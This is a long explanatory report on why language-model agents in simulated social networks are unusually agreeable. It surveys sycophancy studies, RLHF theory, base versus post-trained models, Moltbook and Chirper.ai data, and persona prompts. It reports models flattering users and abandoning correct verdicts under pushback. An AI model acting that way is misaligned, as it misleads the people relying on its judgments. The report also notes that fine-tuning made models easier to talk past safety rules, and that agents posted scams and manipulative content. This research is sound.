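Models also lean towards agreement more than people do when writing essays. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by models and people on debate questions with two clear sides. The models opposed the proposition in 34.5% of their essays, compared with 43.1% for people. They took a strong position in 63.4%, compared with 76.1% for people. An essay isn't a reply to a particular person, so ordinary courtesy can't explain the difference.

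But some current models disagree more than people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which an AI assistant had challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's, and had models write the user's next message. Another model judged whether each message pushed back, by doubting or rejecting what the assistant had said or by insisting on the user's own position.

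| Who wrote the user's next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

All the models except Haiku pushed back more often than people did. The Claude figures come from only 200 of the conversations, so they are less certain, but people's rates in those conversations were about the same as in the full set.

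GPT-6 Luna's result is the strangest, because it pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with the user as when it didn't. Its pushback depended instead on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with the user, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if a judge model considered the assistant's position correct, and 58% of the time if the judge considered it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time in the same two cases.

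In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then restated the claim, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. Huang compares Luna's reply to that of an expert checking facts rather than a user defending a position.

These were private conversations with an assistant, and people may treat other people differently. Pushback also includes a mild "are you sure?", so it isn't the same as anger. Still, the results show that current models don't agree with everything, and they suggest why agents might disagree too little on social media. Many arguments there are about what people want, such as whether a city should scrap its bus lanes, and have no answer to look up. An agent that objects mainly to factual errors could let most such posts pass.

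## How training makes models agreeable

Developers built most of the models that play Marta and her neighbours to be assistants, not social media users. They first train a base model to continue text, then train it further (post-training) to follow instructions, give answers people like and refuse some requests. Every stage could make agents more agreeable, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

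### Reading text and imitating assistants

A base model learns to predict the next word in a collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers usually remove pages they consider low quality, and some also remove abusive ones, so the training text may be less hostile than what people write. The text also overrepresents some groups of people. Bian and colleagues counted mentions of occupations in Google Books, as a rough stand-in for training text. Professionals and managers got about 66% of the mentions but make up about 14% of the world's workers. The count doesn't measure tone or the effect of filtering.

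In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model many requests, each with an example answer, and the model learns to produce similar answers. The examples are written in the voice of a patient assistant. They are unlikely to include a contemptuous reply, such as telling someone who can't sign in to a streaming service to get their own subscription. If the examples contain almost no contempt, the model learns to express it less often just by imitating them, even before any training based on comparing answers.

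Some developers now mix instructions and answers into the later part of pretraining, so a recent "base model" may already have learned some assistant behavior.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training comes next. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

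P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring answer wins more often as the gap grows.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the city should scrap its bus lanes, and the model might give either of two replies:

> You've clearly thought about this, and I see why the empty lanes annoy you. Scrapping them would slow the buses, though.

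> Scrapping them would slow the buses.

Suppose two replies give the same advice, but one is warmer. If raters pick the warmer reply 55% of the time, the gap between the replies' scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

The developer now trains the model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, which has a simple form:

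π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β · r(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and β is the weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the starting model. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the odds of the warm reply after training are (0.55/0.45)^β.

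| Strength of training (β) | Share of warm replies |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At β = 1 the model happens to match the raters. With stronger training it becomes far more uniform than they are, and it almost never gives the blunt reply, which they chose 45% of the time. Even a weak preference can have this effect, but only if it is consistent across requests. If raters preferred warmth in half of all requests and bluntness in the other half, the model would have no general preference to learn.

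Some systems use the scores without retraining the model, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If each draft is equally likely to be warm or blunt, a system that generates four drafts picks a blunt reply only when all four are blunt, which happens one time in 16. The size of the preference makes no difference, so a reward model that scored warmth only slightly higher would have the same effect.

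The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview, explains that DPO trains directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference model.

The formula favours whatever raters prefer, not warmth in particular, so raters who liked bluntness would get a blunt model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, those with that behaviour have a higher average value of e^(β · r). A model that wrote the warm reply 1% of the time before training would write it only 7% of the time afterwards at β = 10. Preference training therefore produces a warm model most easily when imitation has already made warm replies common.

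### What raters prefer

Bian and colleagues tested whether real preference data leans towards cheerful answers in two widely used collections, PRISM and UltraFeedback. People scored the answers in PRISM from 0 to 100, and the answers in UltraFeedback have scores from 0 to 10. The researchers called an answer "preferred" if it scored above the midpoint, and measured sentiment with VADER. Preferred answers were more positive in both collections, with a larger gap in PRISM.

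This fits the theory, but it's weaker evidence than it sounds. The comparison doesn't hold the request constant, so differences in subject could produce the gap. Questions about illness, for example, might get both gloomier answers and lower scores than questions about holidays. Length could also contribute if raters prefer longer answers, since it inflates VADER scores. An AI model produced the scores in UltraFeedback, so that half of the evidence doesn't measure human preferences. Bian and colleagues describe the evidence for their explanation as correlational. Comparing answers of equal length to the same request would be a better test.

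Experiments give firmer evidence about what people like, and they suggest that agreement matters more than warmth. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In one experiment, with 804 participants, the researchers separately varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like.

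Participants rated the endorsing replies as better and were more willing to come back for advice. The warm style had no detectable effect on either measure. An experiment of this size could miss a preference for warmth as slight as 55 to 45, which would still matter, as the table above shows. But if people mainly reward being told they are right, preference training should affect whose side a model takes at least as much as how polite it is.

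Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no increase in sycophancy over time, although the same logic seems to predict that each new generation of models will agree with users more than the last. They wrote 60 opening messages in which a user describes a decision and leans one way, such as toward giving away a lot of money or very little, and sent them to 102 models from 17 companies.

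They also found a likely reason in an experiment with 1,500 participants. The ordinary chatbot already made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. When the researchers prompted it to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and enjoyed it less. This is consistent with the experiment on disputes, which compared endorsement with criticism rather than with even more endorsement. People apparently like a good deal of agreement but not an unlimited amount, so past some point more agreement is no longer rewarded.

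### Refusals and deliberate shaping of character

Developers also train models to refuse requests for harmful text, including abuse. This could explain some of the missing insults in simulated threads, but it is a poor explanation for missing dislikes, because an agent can dislike a post without writing anything.

Refusal training can conflict with agreeableness, since a refusal means turning the user down. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a conflict in an experiment that fine-tuned four models on various sets of conversations. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of sympathetic chats, made three of the four easier to talk into breaking their safety rules. Training on conversations with a character low in agreeableness generally made the models safer, and their wording stayed as warm or became warmer. So a developer can train a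 model to give in less without making it sound colder.

A small amount of training data can change a model's emotional range, as Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) show in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly rejected its answers. Gemma often wrote what read like a breakdown, and 35% of its responses scored at least 5 out of 10 for frustration. After the researchers ran DPO on 280 pairs, each containing a frustrated and a calm response to a number puzzle, that share fell to 0.3%.

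Gemma also stayed calmer on questions other than puzzles, with rude users, and when another model tried to upset it with dismissive remarks and threats. Much of the original frustration was self-reproach, which is different from anger at a stranger's post. But the result is causal evidence that a small amount of preference training can remove negative emotion from situations the training examples never covered. A developer who wanted only a calm helper could easily remove realistic irritation too.

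### The same models before and after

If post-training creates agreeableness, a base model should have less of it than the assistant made from it. That is only partly true.

Soligo and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave each model the beginning of a response and let it write the rest. The three base models expressed similar amounts of frustration. Post-training lowered it in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. When the beginning was still neutral, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Post-training therefore has a large effect on emotional tone, but the direction depends on the developer's training method.

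*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of how readily models give way to a user. It covers 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development, from early pretraining to release. In one test item, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers supply the model's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then either disagrees without giving a reason or makes a neutral remark. The study measures how much more likely the model is to reverse the verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

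| Model | When yielding appeared | Extra probability of reversing |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Already at the first saved version | No clear trend during pretraining |
| OLMo-3 7B | Late pretraining, when instructions entered the data | 0.24 → 0.59 |
| Apertus v1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.10 → 0.27 |

In most of the 30 lines, the base model already yielded before post-training began. The typical change from base model to release was 0.11, in either direction. So preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy. A model could pick up some of it from ordinary text, in which people sometimes back down when challenged.

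*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines the internals of Llama 3.1 8B and reaches a compatible result. In the base model, a stated opinion already affects the answer through certain attention heads, which are small components that move information between words. In the instruction-tuned version, the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model.

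Post-training does determine where a model yields. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. When the user disagreed about the peanuts, the probability of reversing the verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes-3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's assistant. A researcher who replaced one with the other in a simulation might get a similar average level of agreement, but on quite different posts.

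Huang and Cai acknowledge that comparing saved versions of a model can show where in training a change occurred but not what caused it, because developers change the data, the training method and the length of training all at once. Their test is also limited to verdicts on 240 short moral accounts, so it doesn't measure warmth or willingness to press dislike.

### Likeable answers on personality tests

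Personality questionnaires measure something closer to general niceness. One of the standard "Big Five" traits, agreeableness, covers qualities such as kindness and trust. According to *The Personality Illusion* (2025), instruction-tuned models score about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness than models with only pretraining. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are nearly compatible with no difference.

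The scores also depend on how obvious the test is. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024, later published in *PNAS Nexus*), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item questionnaire in batches of one to 20 items, with a new session for each batch. GPT-4's average agreeableness score rose from 3.64 out of 5 with one item at a time to 4.41 with 20, a shift of 1.2 human standard deviations. It also scored as more outgoing, conscientious and open, and less neurotic.

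Stating in the prompt that this was a personality survey shifted GPT-4's answers to a single item about as much as showing it five items did. This suggests that the shift isn't only due to other effects of seeing more items, such as a pull towards consistency within a batch. A tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts explains part of the shift at most. When the researchers reworded every item as its opposite, so that a likeable person would have to disagree, the shift fell by about half.

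All of these models are old, and the effect varied from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to about 1 for GPT-4 and Llama 3 when the batches had ten items. A newer study, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, found agreeableness scores of 4.24 for GPT-3.5 and 4.27 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, against 3.66 for people. So the scores have stayed high without rising. But the study didn't vary how recognisable the test was, so it doesn't replicate the shift.

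Using a questionnaire to check the personas in a simulation can mislead. If Marta's agent answers 20 personality items in a row, the format alone may make her look kinder than her persona specifies. Her answers may also be a poor guide to what she does in the feed, since *The Personality Illusion* focuses on the mismatch between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

### Pleasing the user and being kind to strangers

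Assistants are sycophantic, though sycophancy doesn't fully explain the agents' niceness. Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, but according to The Decoder, GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

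But sycophancy is directed at the person the model is talking to, which in a simulation is the researcher. Pleasing the researcher would mean playing Marta as described, even if the description calls for rudeness. Sycophancy therefore gives the model no particular reason to make Marta like a post written by another agent.

A model that takes a user's side can be less considerate of other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic replies to people in a dispute were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If a model treated Marta's persona as a profile of the user it was meant to please, it would probably back her in arguments and disagree more with her opponents.

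That possibility is plausible, because models do respond to profiles. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people and had models give advice on personal disputes with and without this background. A short memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so a long prompt, which simulated agents also have, may be enough to make some models more agreeable.

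Two further findings suggest that sycophancy and kindness to third parties are separate. Jain, Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than with similar beliefs attributed to someone else. *MTI* (2026), which describes a temperament test for AI agents, compared one base model, Llama 3.1, with its instruction-tuned version. The compliance score changed by 0.50 and the sociality score by 0.02, but this is only weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of models.

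Sycophancy toward users could still contribute to agents' niceness toward each other. Most of the opinions a model responds to in post-training come from its user, so it might respond to any quoted opinion the same way. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same post twice, once as a message from the user and once as a stranger's post in a feed. If approval fell sharply in the feed, sycophancy would explain much of the approval of the user's message but little of the niceness that remained. The agents that upvoted a comment about library hours did so even though its author was not their user, which suggests that much of the approval would remain in the feed. Most likely, both habits come partly from the same training, and neither causes the other.

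### Right for an assistant, wrong for a simulator?

Raters' preferences are arguably a sensible guide to how an assistant should behave, since someone who wants help with a tax form gains nothing from contempt. But a simulator has to reproduce what people do, including behavior they wouldn't praise in others.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this difference with 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The models read the record of a game in which a person was bargaining, negotiating a price, deciding whether to trust a seller or choosing whether to cooperate. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to each option with what the person chose. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When the models were explicitly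 asked to predict what a human would do, the post-trained version still predicted people worse in 105 of 108 comparisons.

The result reversed when players had no history. Post-trained models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games. Even within bargaining, they led 61 to 32 in the first round, then trailed 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart attribute this to what develops between players over time, such as retaliation, which people engage in even though raters wouldn't approve of it.

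A feud in a long thread resembles the later rounds, while a vote on a stranger's post is closer to a single round. Replacing the assistant with a base model might therefore make feuds more realistic but do little for votes. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the study predicted other players' choices instead of making their own, and the people were playing against language models.

Politeness may well be the right default for an assistant, but too much agreement is a fault in an assistant as well as in a simulated user. In a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants wrote to the other person in their dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Conlon and Schwardmann found milder consequences. Despite its slant, the ordinary chatbot's advice brought people with opposite leanings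 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened that benefit.

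## What happens when agents answer one another

Each agent in a simulation reads the other agents' posts, so each reply, along with its tone, becomes part of the next agent's prompt. Suppose Marta complains about bus fares and another agent answers mildly. A third agent reads both and will probably stay mild, because language models tend to continue a text in its existing style. By the tenth reply, the prompt may contain nine mild replies and no angry ones.

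If agents only copied one another's tone, an angry thread would stay angry. The tone drifts towards kindness only if each agent also has a mild default, so that every reply is a little less angry than the last. Bian and colleagues saw sentiment rise in larger groups of agents, but those groups also had longer conversations.

### Pairs with opposite opinions

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether pairs of agents disagree as much as their opinions imply. They chose nine statements, ranging from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to "Immigration is a benefit to our country". For each statement, they built 4,800 agents with different combinations of age, gender, region, type of neighbourhood and education. They also gave each agent either no instruction about the topic, a mild one such as "You drink Pepsi", or a strong one such as "You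 like Pepsi and abhor Coca-Cola".

Each agent first rated the statement from 1 to 5 on its own. The researchers then paired agents, let them talk for up to five turns each, and had another model, Qwen3 32B, score how much they agreed, also from 1 to 5. The main results come from agents running on Gemma 3 12B.

Opposed agents did disagree, with an average final agreement of 1.90 between agents with ratings of 1 and 5, compared with 3.76 between agents with the same rating. But when both opposed agents had the strong instruction, they agreed 0.20 points more than other opposed pairs, although a firmer stance should have lowered their agreement. Among agents with the same rating, the strong instruction raised agreement by 0.48 points, as expected. Only one of the nine models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, shifted in the expected direction in both cases.

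The difference of 0.20 is small, and the firmly instructed opponents still mostly disagreed. The mix of topics could also explain the difference. Perhaps few agents reject taxes outright unless instructed to, so the two groups of opposed pairs may have discussed different topics. Among pairs with identical ratings, the topic alone changed agreement by up to 0.71 points.

In a second result that looks more dramatic, pairs of agents that both liked something averaged 4.8, while pairs that both disliked it averaged only 2.6. Mooney and colleagues expected the two scores to be about equal because, according to a psychological theory, a shared dislike unites people as much as a shared liking. They didn't run the conversations with people. If the result is right, simulated users would be bad at bonding over a shared complaint, which real users often do.

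But the judge may have produced much of this gap. In one printed example, both agents dislike spring. One says "Nah, Fall's the best" and the other says "Absolutely not. Spring's just muddy and full of sneezes." The judge still gave them a 2 at every turn. Another pair, who both opposed immigration, ended on a 1. Each conversation opens by asking whether the statement is true, so two agents who dislike the same thing both answer no, and the judge seems to have scored some of those answers as disagreement between the agents.

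These conversations provide little evidence about whether agents gradually persuade each other, because Mooney and colleagues analysed only the final scores. In the 12 conversations they print, the score never moved by more than one point.

### Who decides what appears on Moltbook

Moltbook has much longer records of agents answering one another. Its agents had written 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments by the end of July 2026, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026).

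*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. Its owner runs OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an AI agent working on the owner's computer, and installs Moltbook as an add-on. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or post.

Owners can add their own instructions. For example, one set of rules in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) lets an agent upvote at its discretion and includes the line "better to engage than stay silent". Researchers generally can't see an agent's model or prompt, as Di Ciocco and colleagues point out. Some "agents" may be people, which *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) lists as a limitation.

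The evidence on how much owners steer their agents is mixed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no overlap between agents' descriptions of themselves and their owners' profiles on X. Owners used words such as "founder" and "crypto", while agents used words such as "helpful". This suggests that many owners left their agents' characters close to the default.

Hostile posts may be different. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the content that made Moltbook famous, including manifestos against humans, came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of direct human prompting. One sign was irregular timing, since an agent on a timer should act at regular intervals and a person usually doesn't. But this is weak evidence of a person, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running, many of which typically went less than a minute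 between actions. So owners probably prompted some of the hostility on Moltbook, but nobody knows how much.

Moltbook also encouraged agents to be friendly. It instructed them to "be the friend who shows up", welcome newcomers and upvote helpful posts, so the site doesn't show how models behave without guidance.

### How far a bad mood spreads

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) tracked sentiment across 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments. Its classifier labelled each text negative, neutral or positive, and agreed with human labels on 84% of 300 test items.

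Negative posts drew an average of 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. Many neutral posts may have offered nothing to answer. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 64% of posts in the largest community were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. That probably doesn't explain why positive posts drew so few comments, so negativity does seem to attract agents' attention.

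The replies were less negative than the posts that attracted them:

| What the agent replied to | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative post or comment | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral post or comment | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive post or comment | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

Agents write neutral replies about half the time, whether or not they are answering negative content. This is a weaker claim than Ben chaabane and colleagues' conclusion that agents neutralise negativity, but it is the one their control supports. When they shuffled the replies at random, 53.7% of those assigned to negative content were neutral, almost exactly the real share. Compared with this shuffled baseline, negative content raises the share of negative replies from 19.6% to 29.7% and lowers the share of positive ones from 26.7% to 17.0%.

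Agents pass on negativity, but they pass on cheerfulness more strongly. A positive post or comment gets a positive reply 45.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for comments in general.

We can use the table to estimate how long a bad mood lasts. Assume that the tone of each reply depends only on the item it answers. After a negative comment, 29.7% of first replies are negative. The share for the reply to that reply is

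0.297 × 0.297 + 0.534 × 0.174 + 0.170 × 0.113 ≈ 0.20

The three terms cover the cases where the first reply was negative, neutral or positive. By the third reply the share is about 18%, compared with 17% in a chain that started with a positive comment, so the mood of the opening comment has almost no effect by then. This is only a rough estimate, because real agents can see more of the thread than the last comment.

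Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of Moltbook threads with comments, no comment got a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. A quarrel needs people to reply to each other, so Moltbook would have few long quarrels even if its agents were bad-tempered. Ben chaabane and colleagues have no matching table for people, so we can't tell from their results whether human threads stay negative for longer.

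Open anger is very rare. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) examined 232,000 posts from the first 12 days, and anger was the strongest emotion in just 63 of them (0.03%). The emotion classifier rated 73% of posts as mainly neutral, so it could have missed milder irritation. The paper's sentiment figures (19.5% positive, 13.9% negative and the rest neutral) are less trustworthy, because when Ben chaabane and colleagues tested the same sentiment classifier on their 300 items, it agreed with the human labels on only 39%.

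Brach and colleagues suggest that upvotes make agents more agreeable over time. In their account, agreeable posts collect upvotes and rise in the rankings, other agents see them, and those agents then write more posts of the same kind. This could happen, but they don't test it. Testing it would require checking whether agreeable posts get more upvotes than other posts, and whether agents who see them change their tone afterwards.

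### Harmful posts and the votes they get

Moltbook looks far from gentle in other counts. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 2.5 million posts and comments and put 27.6% in three harmful categories.

| Label | What it covers | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | Appeals to fear, anti-human rhetoric, demands for obedience, "love-bombing" | 17.3% |
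| Malicious | Scams, leaks of private data, instructions for abuse | 7.2% |

Most of this isn't hostility in the usual sense. A scam can be perfectly polite, and love-bombing means overwhelming somebody with affection.

The labels are also rough. Two experts labelled 44,376 posts by hand, and a program then gave every other item the label of the examples closest to it in meaning. An item can resemble a toxic example because it covers the same subject, even if it is less rude. That may be why the program rated only 0.2% of political items as safe and 36% as toxic.

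Ten accounts produced 20.5% of the harmful items, and other agents ignored most of what they wrote. Together the accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, but these totals appear to cover everything they wrote, which was about 276,000 items if we work backwards from the harmful share of each account's output. At least 70% of the items therefore got no upvote.

Agents can evidently turn against an account, but they did so for only one of the ten. That account received 165 of the 218 downvotes, and 99% of what it wrote was labelled harmful. Downvotes made up 2.7% of the votes it received, compared with 0.07% for the other nine accounts, which is well below the 0.5% for the average author.

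Downvotes are just as scarce across the whole site:

| What agents voted on | Upvotes | Downvotes | Downvotes as a share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,156,630 | 19,340 | 0.61% |
| Comments | 851,483 | 1,084 | 0.13% |
| Both | 4,008,113 | 20,424 | 0.51% |

De Marzo and colleagues found 0.31% in a different collection of Moltbook data, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both estimates are far below any human rate.

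Moltbook's instructions help explain why 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. The checklist didn't include voting until about March 1, 2026, when a new version instructed agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". The missing step doesn't directly explain why agents that did vote almost always voted up, although instructions that recommend upvotes could make that more likely.

The same instructions recommended correcting posts that were wrong, and agents rarely did that either. A program that detects arguments found support for the post in 34% of cases and conflict in 0.01%. The program was trained on human debates, so it may miss some of the ways agents disagree, but disagreement could be common only if it missed nearly all of it.

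### Toxic accounts on Chirper.ai

Findings from the older site Chirper.ai differ on who is hostile. Hashemi and Macy studied 7 million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024, so the models are several generations old. All the agents had a memory and could give dislikes, and most had a persona, which Chirper.ai calls a backstory.

Most toxic posts came from a large number of moderately toxic accounts, not from a few extreme ones. Hashemi and Macy note that earlier research found the same pattern in people. The contrast with Moltbook's ten accounts is partly due to the definition of harm used there, which includes scams and manipulation that one automated account can produce in bulk.

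Among agents that had posted something toxic, 80% got slightly more engagement on their other posts than on their toxic ones, while the remaining 20% got far more on their toxic posts. Engagement is the sum of likes, views and comments, so a high score could come from approval, curiosity or many objections.

Toxic agents also clustered together less than toxic people do. Hashemi and Macy measured this with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if toxic and non-toxic accounts connect at random and 1 if accounts connect only with their own kind.

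| Which accounts count as toxic | Agents on Chirper.ai | People, in two human networks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic post | 0.064 | 0.125 and 0.150 |
| At least four toxic posts | 0.100 | 0.200 and 0.228 |

Agents scored about half as high as people under both definitions. A simulation with this weakness could have a realistic number of hostile users and still not produce the hostile circles that form on real platforms.

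Chirper.ai also offers some evidence that agents influence one another over long periods. The agents' posts gradually became less like their backstories, while agents connected by a follow became about six times as similar to each other over a year. Agents without backstories showed the same trend. But every agent might have drifted towards one common style, which would make connected agents more alike even if they didn't influence each other. Hashemi and Macy found that posts became easier to identify as AI-written over time, which also fits that explanation. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same year would help separate the effects of influence and common drift.

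### Is hostility scarce, or disapproval of it?

*AI-human hybrid conversations* found Moltbook less toxic than Reddit, which seems to contradict the 27.6% mostly because the labels differ. The paper's toxicity classifier detects rude and abusive language, so the fair comparison is with the 3.1% of items that Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled toxic in the narrow sense. That is less than half of the roughly 7% typical of ordinary news discussion among people.

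The samples differ as well. *AI-human hybrid conversations* used threads on subjects such as gaming and relationships, while Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled items from across the site, including its cryptocurrency promotions. They labelled nearly half of the economics items malicious, and a sample of threads about games would contain few such items.

The ten prolific accounts matter less than their share of the harm suggests, because about 25% of the items from other accounts also have one of the three harmful labels.

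Agents show less hostility than people do, and far less disapproval. The average toxicity score on Moltbook is about an eighth of Reddit's, and the share of downvotes is about a fiftieth of the 26% for Reddit users with public votes. The voting comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because Moltbook's instructions promoted upvotes. Owners may also have prompted some of the hostile posts, so agents' unprompted hostility could be rarer than the toxicity scores imply.

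Adding a few abusive users to a simulation would therefore fix only the smaller problem. The larger one is how the other agents respond. On a real forum, other people would vote the abuse down, argue with it or complain about it, but Moltbook's agents mostly ignored it.

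## Why persona prompts produce either mild agents or caricatures

Adding hostile users to a simulation usually means writing hostility into their personas, which is hard to do in moderation. Some personas hardly change an agent's tone. The persona agents that replied to Reddit posts, for example, were still much less toxic than people. Other personas turn an agent into a caricature by exaggerating one trait and leaving out the rest of the person. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) raised this concern early and proposed CoMPosT, a framework for measuring caricature in simulated people.

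### How a survey answer becomes an instruction

Older simulations without language models often represent an agent's opinion as a number between −1 and 1, and the programmer writes the rule that turns the number into behaviour. An opinion of −0.9 about a politician could make an agent much less likely to share that politician's posts without changing how it responds to posts about gardening.

A persona has no rule for how much an attitude should affect each post. For example, the prompt might contain the sentence "You hate Donald Trump" without specifying how much that should matter for a post about gardening.

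*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) describes how such sentences get into a prompt. Its personas come from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey in which voters rated parties, politicians and groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Anything a voter rated 10 or lower goes on the agent's hate list, and anything rated 90 or higher goes on its love list. An agent based on a voter who gave Trump a 10 therefore hates him, but if the voter had given him an 11, the agent would have no stated feeling about him.

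The ratings also don't record how much a voter cares. Marta might rate a party leader 5 out of 100 when an interviewer asks, then not think about him for a month. But her agent is told "You hate him" before every post it reads, even posts about football. Adding "You never talk about politics" may not help, because mentioning a topic in a prompt can make the agent bring it up, which Michailidis and colleagues call "ironic rebound".

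### Removing the partisan statements

Michailidis and colleagues measured the effect of these sentences by running 500 agents on a simulated version of Twitter for 5,000 steps, repeating each setting 10 times with different random seeds. At each step, one agent read ten posts and then reposted one, shared a news headline with a comment, or did nothing. An agent that reposted a post also saw its author's short biography and could follow them. The agents couldn't dislike or reply, so hostility towards the other party showed up mainly as not following its members.

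The researchers first removed the love and hate lists from the personas, then party identification ("You are a strong Democrat"), and then the past vote ("You voted for Joe Biden in 2020"). Even the most reduced personas still included the voter's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the problems the voter considered most important.

Before each simulation, the agents rated both parties, said which party's members were honest or selfish, and said whom they would follow. Afterwards the researchers measured how divided the network was with the E-I index:

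EI = (E − I) / (E + I)

Here E is the number of ties between the parties and I is the number within them. The index is −1 if nobody follows an opponent and 0 if half of all ties cross party lines. The share of cross-party ties is (1 + EI) / 2.

| Persona | Gap between ratings of own and other party | Judgments of character, and whom agents would follow | Cross-party ties in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
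| Complete | About 15 points wider than in the survey | Extremely partisan | Almost none |
| Without love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also without party | Narrower than in the survey | Less partisan | Republicans near the Twitter rate, Democrats below it |
| Also without past vote | Narrower than in the survey | Less partisan still | Democrats near the Twitter rate |

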